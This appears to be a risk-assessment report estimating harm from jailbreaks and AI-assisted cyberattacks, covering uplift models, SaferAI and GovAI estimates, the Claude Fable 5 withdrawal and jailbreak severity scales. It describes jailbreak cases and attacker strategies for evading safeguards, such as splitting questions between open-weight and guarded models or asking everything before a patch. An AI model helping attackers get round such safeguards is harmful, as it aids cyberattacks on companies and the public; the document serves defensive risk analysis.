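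Acting within a month also doesn't undo the help novices received in the meantime. In the invented example, about 12 or 13 projects are under way at any time. If each progresses at the unguarded pace for one month, the expected number of successes rises by about 0.03, which is more than half the guarded model's normal yearly uplift.

This assumes that novices keep asking a fixed number of questions a day. They might instead ask all their questions at once and save the answers. If they could then finish their projects at the unguarded pace, the increase would be about 0.18, even counting only projects already under way. Many later questions depend on what goes wrong in the laboratory, so novices probably couldn't ask all of them in advance. But the more they can ask early, the less a one-month deadline reduces the risk.

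### Harms that need few requests or little time

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that their safety case is hard to justify when someone can cause significant harm with only a few requests. Patches and bans delay an attacker mainly when he has to keep returning. If he needs only one answer, a single working jailbreak is enough, and a later patch won't stop him.

An attacker can also make fewer requests by choosing them carefully. The risk model assumes that a novice asks the guarded model everything he would have asked an unguarded one, in the same order. He could instead take most of his questions to an open-weight model and ask the guarded model only the few that the open-weight model can't answer. The developer should therefore also calculate how much uplift those few answers would give on their own.

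Fast attacks are a separate difficulty because they leave the developer little time to respond. Suppose people launch 200 short cyberattacks a month, each finished in an afternoon. With working safeguards, one in 10,000 succeeds because of the model's help, which gives 0.24 successes a year. A universal jailbreak raises that rate to 5%. Attacks begin succeeding the same day, so there is no gradual rise this time. The developer should expect 10 successes if it takes a month to respond and about 0.33 if it takes a day, which is still more than in a full year with working safeguards.

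Attacks this fast have become more plausible since the paper appeared. AISI's report of December 2025 found that leading models still struggled on a cyber range, a network of computers built to resemble a real target. A year later, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest range AISI had built (Kovacs, 2026, *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*). A range tests what a model can do, not whether safeguards would stop a customer from using it that way. But if a model can carry out a long attack by itself, an attacker may need to make only a few requests, and a risk estimate that counts only projects of more than two weeks would miss that attacker.

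Some kinds of harm can also be caused in too many ways for one set of requests to represent. For these, Clymer and colleagues suggest testing tasks that are especially easy or close to harmless uses. If red-teamers can't get help even with those, they probably can't get help with the rest. Clymer and colleagues leave open how to handle harms that happen too quickly for a developer to respond.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* also mentions making society harder to attack, for example by strengthening critical infrastructure against cyberattacks. In the uplift model, this lowers the chance of success or the damage D. If better defences halved every chance of success in the invented example, the guarded model's uplift would fall from 0.05 to 0.025, and the unguarded model's from 0.45 to 0.225. Such defences also work against an attack that takes only an afternoon, because they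 are in place before the jailbreak appears.

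## A cyberattack model that multiplies actors, attempts, success and harm

Criminals already attack companies in large numbers without AI, so an estimate of AI-assisted cyberattacks can start from records of past attacks instead of from the time it takes to evade safeguards. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, took this approach in December 2025, borrowing from nuclear risk assessment. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine models, for attacks ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. All nine have the same form:

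expected harm per year = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

This calculation resembles N × k × p with a factor for harm added, but the inputs mean something different. An attempt is an attack on a company, not a request to an AI system, and success means that the attack worked. The models assume that attackers have full use of the AI, so they don't include safeguards.

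### Ransomware without AI

The most detailed model covers groups of about ten criminals who break into small businesses, steal and encrypt their data, and demand a ransom. To estimate the number of such groups, Murray and colleagues start with about 700 affiliates, who carry out attacks using a larger gang's ransomware. They assume that 200 are groups of the right size. Of those 200, 40% attack businesses this small. Of the groups that do, 40% both steal and encrypt data, and 29% of the groups that do both get in through flaws in internet-facing software. That leaves about ten groups.

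For the probability of success, they divide the attack into stages using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. An attack succeeds only if every stage does, so they multiply the probabilities, each of which assumes that the previous stage succeeded. Nine stages have a real chance of failure:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 ≈ 0.064

AI's effect depends heavily on which stage it helps with. Raising the success rate of the 50% stage to 100% would double the number of successful attacks, while doing the same for a 90% stage would add only 11%.

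A successful attack costs the victim about $650,000 in recovery and an average of $165,000 in ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and those who do pay about $550,000. With 200 attempts per group, the yearly harm is

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

Murray and colleagues compare part of their model with outside data. The ten groups in the model would collect about $21 million a year in ransoms. Scaling this up to everyone they think works as an affiliate gives roughly $600 million, compared with $813 million in ransoms reported worldwide in 2024. The match is encouraging, but it covers only ransoms, which make up a fifth of the modelled damage.

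The number of attempts is much less certain, because few people report attacks that failed. Murray and colleagues estimated it in three ways, got 150, 350 and 400, and settled on 200. The 350 comes from an estimate that each person carries out three or four successful attacks a year. But much of the evidence for that estimate is a count of successes per affiliate, and elsewhere in the model an affiliate is a whole group. If the three or four successes belong to a group of ten, the same calculation gives 35 attempts instead of 350.

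### Estimating what AI adds

These figures assume that attackers get no useful help from AI. To estimate how AI would change them, SaferAI used two benchmarks as indicators. Cybench consists of hacking puzzles, ranked by how long the fastest human team needed to solve them, and BountyBench uses real flaws from bug bounties. Experts estimated, for example, how likely attackers would be to get through a given stage with an AI that could solve every task up to a certain difficulty.

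Some of these links are weak. The chance that a victim pays depends partly on negotiation, which neither benchmark tests, but the model links that chance to Cybench scores. Several experts said it was hard to generalise from Cybench to the chance of payment.

SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each input and difficulty level, they gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lay between those two. They then discussed their answers in an online workshop led by superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, and estimated again. One scenario required about 50 sets of estimates from each expert, took eight weeks and cost about $10,000.

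For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI had a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, answer as five different kinds of expert. One human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

A simulation then picks one expert at random, draws a value for every input from that expert's ranges, and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times gives a distribution of yearly harm. The table shows the small-business ransomware scenario, with the language model's estimates in the last two columns. "Saturated" means an AI that can solve even the hardest of the chosen benchmark tasks.

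| | No AI | Late-2025 AI | Saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Probability of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.91 million | $0.95 million |
| Product of these most likely values | about $100 million | about $260 million | about $590 million |
| Most likely total in the simulation | – | $103 million | $196 million |
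| 90% range in the simulation | – | $9 million to $1.7 billion | $30 million to $2.9 billion |

The published figures of $102 million without AI and $103 million with it are not directly comparable, because the first is a product of most likely values and the second is the most likely value of a product, which can be much lower. Multiplying the most likely values in both cases implies that late-2025 AI raises the harm about 2.5 times and saturated AI nearly six times.

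In both cases, the expected harm is higher than the figure given, because a few very bad outcomes pull the average up. If the simulated totals are roughly lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve, the 90% ranges imply averages of about $450 million and $780 million. Leading AI models have since beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, so the saturated column is probably the better guide to today's models.

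Because the model is a product, logarithms can divide an increase among its factors:

share due to one factor = ln(factor with AI / factor without AI) / ln(harm with AI / harm without AI)

With the most likely values, the higher probability of success accounts for about 59% of the increase from late-2025 AI, and the additional groups account for 20%. For saturated AI, the additional groups' share rises to 33%. Murray and colleagues found that no single factor dominated across all nine scenarios.

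The experts estimated that AI would add much more harm than the language model estimated. Their probability estimates were close, differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. The language model's estimates of quantities, such as the number of groups or the damage, were up to 70% lower. These gaps compound when the inputs are multiplied, since three inputs that are each 54% lower reduce the product tenfold. The experts' estimate of the increase in total harm could be more than ten times the language model's.

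In two of the nine scenarios, the language model's estimates implied that late-2025 AI would reduce the harm. It reasoned that the AI would hinder skilled attackers. Murray and colleagues also noticed that it often gave narrower ranges than the no-AI estimates had, which cut off the high values and lowered the average. At least part of the apparent reduction in harm therefore came from how the language model expressed its uncertainty. The results for the other scenarios, which no panel of experts estimated, deserve less trust for the same reason.

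### When the inputs rise together

Multiplying the averages of several inputs gives the average harm only if the inputs don't vary together. For any two quantities X and Y,

average of (X × Y) = (average of X) × (average of Y) + covariance of X and Y

The covariance is positive when X and Y tend to be high at the same time. Suppose two kinds of year are equally likely, and attackers are most numerous when they are most likely to succeed:

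| | Groups | Attempts per group | Probability of success | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet year | 4 | 200 | 2% | 16 |
| Busy year | 16 | 200 | 10% | 320 |
| Average | 10 | 200 | 6% | 168 |

Multiplying the averages gives 10 × 200 × 0.06 = 120 successful attacks, but the true average is 168. The covariance between the number of groups and the probability of success is 0.24, and multiplying it by 200 attempts gives the difference of 48. At $0.8 million per success, the expected harm is $134 million instead of $96 million.

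If damage per success also rose, from $0.4 million in quiet years to $1.2 million in busy ones, the expected harm would be $195 million, about twice the product of the averages. If attackers were instead most numerous when success was least likely, there would be only 72 successful attacks on average. A newly published software flaw could easily raise the chance of success and the number of attackers together, and so could a jailbreak that spreads online.

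SaferAI's simulation draws all the inputs from one expert at a time, so an expert who is pessimistic about everything produces some very high totals. But it treats the inputs as independent within each expert's estimates, so it doesn't represent years in which more attackers and easier targets coincide.

Mistakes in the inputs can also offset each other. The estimate of 350 attempts came from dividing the number of successes by an assumed 10% success rate. If the true rate were 5%, there would be 700 attempts and the same number of successes. A simulation that draws attempts and success rate independently can combine 700 attempts with a 10% success rate, which would double the original number of successes.

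### Whether to ask for the total directly

In an online discussion of the models, one critic argued that SaferAI should describe an AI system's abilities to experts and ask them to estimate the total yearly damage directly. If attacks became very profitable, more people would attack. If losses grew, companies would spend more on defence, and governments might step in. Experts estimating a total can account for these reactions, which the multiplication leaves out.

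The published inputs partly support the point about profit. Without AI, each group collects about $2.1 million a year in ransoms, or $210,000 per member before costs. With late-2025 AI, each group collects about $5 million, but the number of groups rises only from 10 to 12. That small increase may still be right, because some of the experts thought that reputation and contacts limit entry more than skill does. LockBit, a large ransomware gang, also required a deposit of one bitcoin from new affiliates. Better defences would lower the total, so we can't tell whether the static model's estimate is too high or too low.

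SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and pointed to studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking a question into parts improved estimates. They also thought it easier to get experts to agree on narrow questions. With a broad question, two experts might give different totals because they have different attacks in mind. Separate inputs also show where the risk comes from, which helps people decide what defences to strengthen.

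The critic thought that last point was a poor reason to prefer them. If experts agree on every input but disagree about the total, they must disagree about how to combine the inputs, and SaferAI made that choice for them.

In reply, the researchers conceded that their models are static and treat the factors as independent. They could add dependence, but experts would then have to estimate how strongly each pair of inputs moves together, and bad estimates could make the result worse. They hoped to check the detailed estimates against direct ones but had not compared the two. Experts who are asked a direct question may also overlook feedback, so the best way to settle the dispute is to ask the same people both kinds of question.

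### Two ways of estimating the damage from worms

Halstead and Righetti (2026), researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), did ask both questions in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They studied worms (malware that spreads by itself) that encrypt or destroy data. They estimate that the two best-known, WannaCry and NotPetya, caused damage of about $1 billion and $10 billion respectively in 2017.

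Respondents to their survey considered what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop the powerful exploits that such worms need, within three months of full-time work. In this scenario, the AI model had no safeguards and anyone could download it. The survey ran in waves between July 2025 and January 2026, each with 17 to 21 respondents, including cybersecurity experts and superforecasters.

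The decomposition is simpler than SaferAI's. For each of five classes of attacker, from amateurs to leading states, it multiplies the probability that the class is capable of an attack by the probability that someone in it is willing. If the result for class i is p_i, then

expected damage from the first major attack = [1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − p₅)] × damage per attack

Halstead and Righetti count only the first major attack because that attack could lead to better defences or to copycats, and they didn't want to guess which. Stopping at the first attack avoids much of the critic's objection but leaves out the damage from later attacks.

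The formula also assumes that the classes act independently. Under that assumption, if each of the five classes has a 10% chance of attacking, the chance of at least one attack is 41%. If all five depend on the same leaked exploit, that chance could be as low as 10%. WannaCry and NotPetya, for example, both used exploits leaked from the US National Security Agency.

According to the decomposition, the AI would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage. The direct questions gave these median answers for 2026:

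| Question | Experts, without and with the AI | Superforecasters, without and with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm that causes at least $10 billion of damage | about 12%, 41% | about 5%, 15% |
| Total damage from all data-damaging worms | $15 billion, $67 billion | $10 billion, $33 billion |

Assuming that a major attack would cause $10 billion to $100 billion of damage, Halstead and Righetti calculate that the experts' answers to the first question imply expected damage of $2.4 billion without the AI, and the superforecasters' answers imply $990 million. The two groups' answers to the second question imply about six and ten times as much, respectively. Although the second question also covers smaller and later attacks, they find those totals implausible because past damage averaged around $1 billion a year and most of the harm from worms should come from the largest attacks.

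Very unlikely outcomes may explain much of the gap. Halstead and Righetti asked for the probability of each range of damage, multiplied it by the damage, and added up the results. Respondents could then adjust the total. The median expert put the chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion at 0.095%. At the midpoint of that range, this answer adds about $5 billion a year, several times the historical average. Few people can judge whether such a chance is one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, but the difference changes the total by billions of dollars.

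So asking directly didn't produce a more believable total. The relative increase varied much less, at about three to five times for both groups and both questions. A developer could reasonably rely more on that ratio than on any of the dollar amounts.

The survey also gives some reason to doubt SaferAI's claim that narrow questions make agreement easier. Halstead and Righetti found that respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk but strongly disagreed about its parts, especially how willing states are to attack and how capable mid-level attackers are. Asking only about the total risk would not have revealed that people who expected similar damage disagreed about who would cause it. That disagreement matters for safeguards, which may stop a lone hacker but not a state.

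### Putting safeguards back into the estimate

Murray and colleagues left safeguards out because they thought determined attackers could already get past them. They suggest that future versions multiply by the probability that an attacker gains unrestricted access to the AI. That factor should apply only to the harm that the AI adds, since criminals who can't get past the safeguards can still attack without it. If a is the probability of access, then

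harm = harm without AI + a × (harm with AI − harm without AI)

With a = 20% and the rounded products for late-2025 AI, the yearly harm is $100 million + 0.2 × $160 million = $132 million. Multiplying the whole $260 million by 20% would give $52 million, which wrongly implies that a well-guarded AI roughly halved the ransomware harm that existed before it.

The probability of access also differs from the bypass probability p, because an attacker can try many times and needs only one reusable jailbreak. If the groups share jailbreaks, nearly all may have access in one year and none in the next.

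Access probably depends on skill too. Respondents to the GovAI survey generally expected safeguards to hold back low-skilled attackers much more than sophisticated ones. Suppose that half the groups are skilled and account for 80% of the $160 million, and that 30% of them get access, compared with 10% of the others. The average probability of access is still 20%, but the AI adds about $42 million in damage a year instead of $32 million, because the groups more likely to get access also do more damage.

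## The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 over one reported jailbreak

An estimate of yearly failures or yearly harm doesn't settle how much is acceptable. In June 2026, the US government made that judgment for Claude Fable 5 after a report of a single jailbreak. It used export controls, which, according to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), it had never before used to restrict an AI model.

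### From release to return

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on Tuesday, 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 had much stronger safeguards and was open to the public. On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told US officials that its researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also called officials before the government acted on Friday.

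The two sides describe that Friday differently. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government phoned at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes and didn't explain the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred it from giving any foreign national access to either model without a licence. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reason for the restrictions, according to News Times (2026). The order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. Since Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, it shut off both models for everyone.

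Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) that on 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, but kept Fable 5 restricted and reserved the right to change the terms. Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June after a review. Anthropic restored public access on 1 July, about 18 days after withdrawing it.

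### The government's reasons

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the administration's account on 13 June, the day after the order. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner had found a way past the guardrails between Fable 5 and the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos. He said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had then refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that a source close to Anthropic denied the company had refused to resolve the issue.

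Other remarks to Axios suggest that officials weren't demanding a model without jailbreaks. One official said other models didn't threaten national security because they were below the level set by Mythos. A source familiar with the government's thinking said it would never have issued the order if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access. These remarks imply that the developer of a model this capable must fix the flaw or withdraw the model after the first credible report.

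Other motives may have played a part. The news outlet Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, though Anthropic said nobody raised this in the talks about Fable. Senator Mark Warner pointed to the administration's hostility to Anthropic and questioned whether objective security concerns were behind the order, according to CyberScoop.

In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Liccardo's House office, four members of Congress asked Lutnick what evidence he had required, whether unrestricted models had the same abilities, and what would lead him to lift the order. A developer would need those answers to know which of the failures in a yearly estimate could make it lose the right to offer the model.

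### What the jailbreak produced

Anthropic says the Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. The company then tested other models. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and all eight models it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

Anthropic also showed the researchers' paper to Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a pioneer of bug bounties. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic wasn't paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she says the researchers used code with known or deliberately planted flaws. The models helped repair it, and after several manual steps the researchers had scripts that tested the repairs. She considers this ordinary defensive work, not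 a bypass, and thinks nobody could block it without making the model worse for defenders. Her account and Anthropic's may describe the same output, since a script that checks a repair often has to trigger the flaw.

The comparison with weaker models is good evidence that these answers gave an attacker very little, but weaker evidence about the technique. If other models could easily find the flaws, the tests couldn't show whether the technique would work on flaws that only Fable 5 can find. A better test would use flaws that weaker models miss. If the technique failed on all 60 flaws in such a test, the rule of three would put its success rate on flaws of that kind below 5%.

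Shortly after the launch, a hacker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator separately announced that he had got past Fable 5's restrictions, and he posted screenshots of answers about cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reported the company's reply that some of the answers didn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic said he had got around the model's own refusals but hadn't disabled the separate classifiers. A tester would record several failures here if every non-refusal counted, but might record none if only meaningful help with serious harm did.

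### Both standards in numbers

Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't cause the recall of a model used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying this standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all leading developers.

The company's bounty gives a rough check on this. Participants found two narrow jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours of work on similar safeguards. If the public spends 100,000 hours a year on Fable 5, as assumed earlier, the same rate gives 200 narrow jailbreaks a year and about an 81% chance of at least one in the first three days. The rate is very uncertain because it is based on only two discoveries, but even the low end of its 95% range gives 24 a year. For a 90% chance of a year with none, discoveries would have to be about 1,900 times rarer than in the bounty.

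A standard of no bypasses is therefore unachievable. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) gives a theoretical reason too, describing a proof by Apostol Vassilev, of the US standards institute NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. We still need to estimate how many prompts that succeed people will find in a year, because the proof doesn't show this.

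The officials' apparent standard, that a developer must fix a jailbreak or withdraw the model, is less extreme. How long it would keep a model offline depends on how long a fix takes. With 200 reports a year, a model would be online for an average of 1.8 days before the next report. If each report took it offline for 18 days, as in June, it would be available about 9% of the time. If a fix took one day, it would be available about 65% of the time. So Anthropic's warning is right if every narrow jailbreak counts and fixes are slow, but much too pessimistic if officials act only on serious jailbreaks or let a developer fix them while the model stays online.

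Anthropic's standard also has a gap, because a narrow jailbreak can do a lot of harm. Suppose a jailbreak only helps attackers find flaws in one widely used program, but no other tool can find those flaws. If ten attackers use it and each has a 5% chance of causing $10 million in damage, the expected harm is $5 million. A jailbreak that works on 50 tasks might add almost no harm if weaker models can already do all of them. The company's second argument, that weaker models could produce the same results, is therefore better.

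### The safety margin

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four groups: prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware; high-risk dual uses, such as developing exploits, which security professionals also do; low-risk dual uses, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find; and benign uses, such as debugging. Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block the first two groups.

The classifiers also block a large share of the low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, so someone who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually reach only something harmless. Anthropic put the Amazon bypass, and every other jailbreak reported by 30 June, in this minor category. The exploit demonstration is hard to place in that category because exploit development is on the company's high-risk list.

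A larger margin also means that more requests can count as bypasses. Suppose that in a year people make 1,000 attempts to get harmful help and 10,000 attempts to get harmless help that falls within the margin. With the margin, 0.1% of the harmful attempts and 2% of the harmless ones get through, for a total of 201 bypasses, one of them harmful. Without it, the model answers the harmless requests, so they no longer count as bypasses, but 0.5% of the harmful attempts now succeed. Total bypasses fall from 201 to 5, while harmful ones rise from 1 to 5. A regulator who punished every bypass equally would therefore give developers a reason to shrink the margin.

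### The fix

During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. By lifting the controls, the department accepted a failure rate above zero for the technique that had prompted the order.

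If exactly 1% of attempts got through and each was independent, someone who tried the technique 100 times would have a 63% chance of at least one success, and someone who tried it 300 times would have a 95% chance. The true rate may be lower, since Anthropic said "over 99%" of attempts were blocked. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is about 10%.

Repeated attempts may also be far from independent. If the classifier always misses the same 1% of programs and catches the rest, an attacker who wants one particular program has a 1% chance however often he tries, but an attacker who will accept any of 100 programs still has a 63% chance. The 99% figure applies only to the technique in Amazon's report, and attackers can look for variations.

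Anthropic says that what still gets through isn't detailed enough to help an attacker. If so, the 63% is the chance of an event that counts as a bypass but adds nothing to the expected harm.

The fix may not have reduced the harm much either. When the new classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic's own tests showed that Opus 4.8 could find the same flaws. For flaws like these, the fix mainly changes which model answers. The classifier adds protection only where Fable 5 can do something that Opus 4.8 can't do or refuses to do.

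The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more. If programmers made 10 million such requests a day and the classifier wrongly blocked one more in every 1,000, it would interrupt them 10,000 more times a day. Moussouris later complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that hinder defenders while the flaws remain in their software.

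Frequent false positives also make bans harder to use. If each blocked attempt carried a 10% chance of a permanent ban, an attacker's chance of success in 100 repeats would fall from 63% to about 9%. But an honest programmer whom the classifier wrongly blocked ten times in a year would have a 65% chance of losing his account.

### A scale for severity

The June dispute was hard to settle partly because nobody had an agreed way to say how bad a jailbreak was. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which it had been working on with its security partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and a tester scores each jailbreak on four axes:

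| Axis | What raises the score |
|---|---|
| Capability gain | The jailbreak takes attackers further beyond the tools they already have |
| Breadth | The same technique works on more kinds of offensive task |
| Ease of weaponisation | Turning the technique into a working attack takes less effort and skill |
| Discoverability | Attackers can more easily get hold of the technique |

The tester adds up the scores, and the sum determines the level. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops at CJS-0, regardless of the other three axes. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Anthropic's examples include a CJS-4 for a publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks. A standard attack of the kind found in common tutorials rates CJS-0.

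By Anthropic's account of the Amazon report, the jailbreak added little or no capability, so it would probably rate CJS-0. Officials thought it unlocked dangerous abilities, so they would presumably have scored it much higher. The scale alone wouldn't have resolved this disagreement, but it would have narrowed it to whether the jailbreak gave attackers anything that other tools didn't. An outside laboratory could have tested that within days.

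Adding the scores makes sense if each point stands for a multiplication, because adding logarithms multiplies the quantities behind them. Anthropic says the levels are meant to be exponential, with each several times more serious than the one below. But the sum gives a point the same weight on every axis. A secret, narrow jailbreak that greatly speeds up experts might score 4 + 1 + 1 + 1, and a well-known, broad one that barely improves on public tools might score 1 + 2 + 2 + 2. Both total 7, but nobody has shown that they are equally dangerous.

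### Weighting a yearly count

A developer could use the scale to turn a count of jailbreaks into something closer to a measure of harm:

severity-weighted count = sum over all levels of (jailbreaks at that level × weight of that level)

CJS-0 should have a weight of zero, since the attacker gains nothing. If CJS-1 has a weight of 1 and each further level is b times as serious, the remaining weights are b, b² and b³. Here are two invented years, with b set at 3 and at 10:

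| Level | Jailbreaks in year A | Jailbreaks in year B | Weight if b = 3 | Weight if b = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CJS-0 | 150 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| CJS-1 | 40 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| CJS-2 | 10 | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| CJS-3 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 100 |
| CJS-4 | 0 | 1 | 27 | 1,000 |
| Total number | 200 | 28 | | |
| Weighted count, b = 3 | 70 | 38 | | |
| Weighted count, b = 10 | 140 | 1,025 | | |

Year A had seven times as many jailbreaks. It was also the worse year if each severity level counts three times as much as the one below, but if each counts ten times as much, year B was about seven times worse. The ranking changes when this multiplier, b, is about 4, and "several times more serious" could mean more or less than that. Without agreed weights, two developers could report the same jailbreaks for a year and disagree about whether it was a good year.

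Large weights also make the count depend on events too rare to measure. By the rule of three, a year without a CJS-4 jailbreak is compatible with an average of up to three a year. If b is 10, three such jailbreaks a year would add 3,000 to the expected count, far more than everything else in either year.

The weights must also fit what the developer is counting. Ease of weaponisation and discoverability affect how many people will use a jailbreak and how often, which is useful to know when a jailbreak is new and its spread is uncertain. But N × k × p already includes the number of uses, so the developer should weight individual failures by how much each answer helps the attacker. If attackers use a published jailbreak 10,000 times and a secret one ten times, with the same gain from each use, a count of individual failures already gives the published one 1,000 times as much influence. A higher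 weight for discoverability would count its popularity twice.

Scores also change with time, as in the earlier Log4Shell example. A jailbreak that rates CJS-3 in January might rate CJS-1 in December because other models have caught up. To compare years fairly, a developer should score each failure as of the day it happened. Anthropic would have to do this promptly for Fable 5, since its policy requires it to keep customers' data for only 30 days.

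Anthropic can raise the calculated severity level, for example when a narrow jailbreak reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but can never lower it. This rule suits urgent decisions better than forecasts, because if testers sometimes overestimate severity and nobody can correct the error, the weighted count will be too high on average.

### Rival scales and later proposals

Resilient Cyber compares the draft with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Companies and US agencies used those ratings for years to decide what to fix first, although a rating doesn't show whether anyone is exploiting a flaw. A separate system now estimates how likely a flaw is to be exploited within 30 days. A jailbreak scale would need a similar estimate and information about the system under attack, because a jailbroken customer-service chatbot can do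 much less damage than a jailbroken agent that controls a company's servers. The article also argues that developers shouldn't own the scale that rates their models. It recommends a rival project at OWASP, a software security organisation, which its author helped to found.

CNAS, a Washington think tank, proposed its own four axes shortly before Anthropic's draft appeared. Three roughly match Anthropic's capability gain, breadth and discoverability. The fourth, depth, is whether a jailbreak works for one exchange, a whole conversation or a long task the model carries out as an agent. Depth would capture a difference testers saw in Fable 5, where a jailbreak for single questions was found within hours but one that gave reliable help with a complete attack was not. CNAS would have government agencies reproduce each jailbreak, test it on other models and then choose a proportionate response,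 from a patch to cutting off public access.

By November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, had proposed a rating system for jailbreaks modelled on CVSS. It would grade them by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). The system is still a proposal, and it comes from the companies whose models it would rate.

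## What a yearly target demands of a safeguard

A severity scale does not determine how many jailbreaks of each kind a developer may have in a year. Aviation and nuclear regulators have set numerical limits for catastrophic failures that are too rare to count, and both had to decide what evidence could support such small numbers.

### One in a billion flight hours

US rules for airliners require every catastrophic failure condition to be "extremely improbable", which regulators take to mean an average probability of about one in a billion or less per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces the number to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that faults in aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They assumed that an aircraft had no more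 than 100 such ways to fail catastrophically, and gave each an equal share:

1 in 1,000,000 × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 in 1,000,000,000 per flight hour

The limit therefore applies to each failure condition separately. An aircraft type with 100 such conditions, all exactly at the limit, would average one catastrophic failure every 10 million flight hours.

No manufacturer could confirm the figure by flying, because by the rule of three it would take 3 billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. The FAA relies heavily on design instead. Engineers must assume that any single part can fail on any flight, and no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. If a manufacturer can't show that several failures are independent, the FAA counts them as one. Meeting the figure in a calculation is also not enough if experience indicates that the failure can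 happen. The FAA has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed under the whole set of rules have proved acceptably safe in service.

These figures cover accidents but not attacks. The training company Sassofia (2023) counts lightning and bird strikes as outside events but excludes sabotage. Unlike lightning, an attacker looks for the weakest point, so a safeguard would be harder to rely on than an aircraft system with the same measured failure rate.

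### The reactor study and its critics

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims to keep accidents that damage a reactor's core below one per 10,000 reactor-years. At that limit, a fleet of 100 reactors would average one such accident a century. The NRC (1997) described the figure as a subsidiary objective that helps its staff judge proposed changes to existing plants. It doesn't replace the regulations or defence in depth, the practice of putting several barriers between a fault and the public. Advisers wanted to make it a fundamental goal in 1996, according to an NRC policy paper, but the commission refused, according to an NRC transcript from 2000.

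Engineers would need about 30,000 reactor-years without core damage to show from experience alone that reactors meet the target, so they calculate the frequency instead. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces this approach to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, known as WASH-1400. The study used fault trees and event trees. A fault tree starts from a failure and works back through the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens as each safety system works or fails. Engineers can then calculate the frequency of an accident that has never happened by multiplying the probabilities along each path and adding up the paths.

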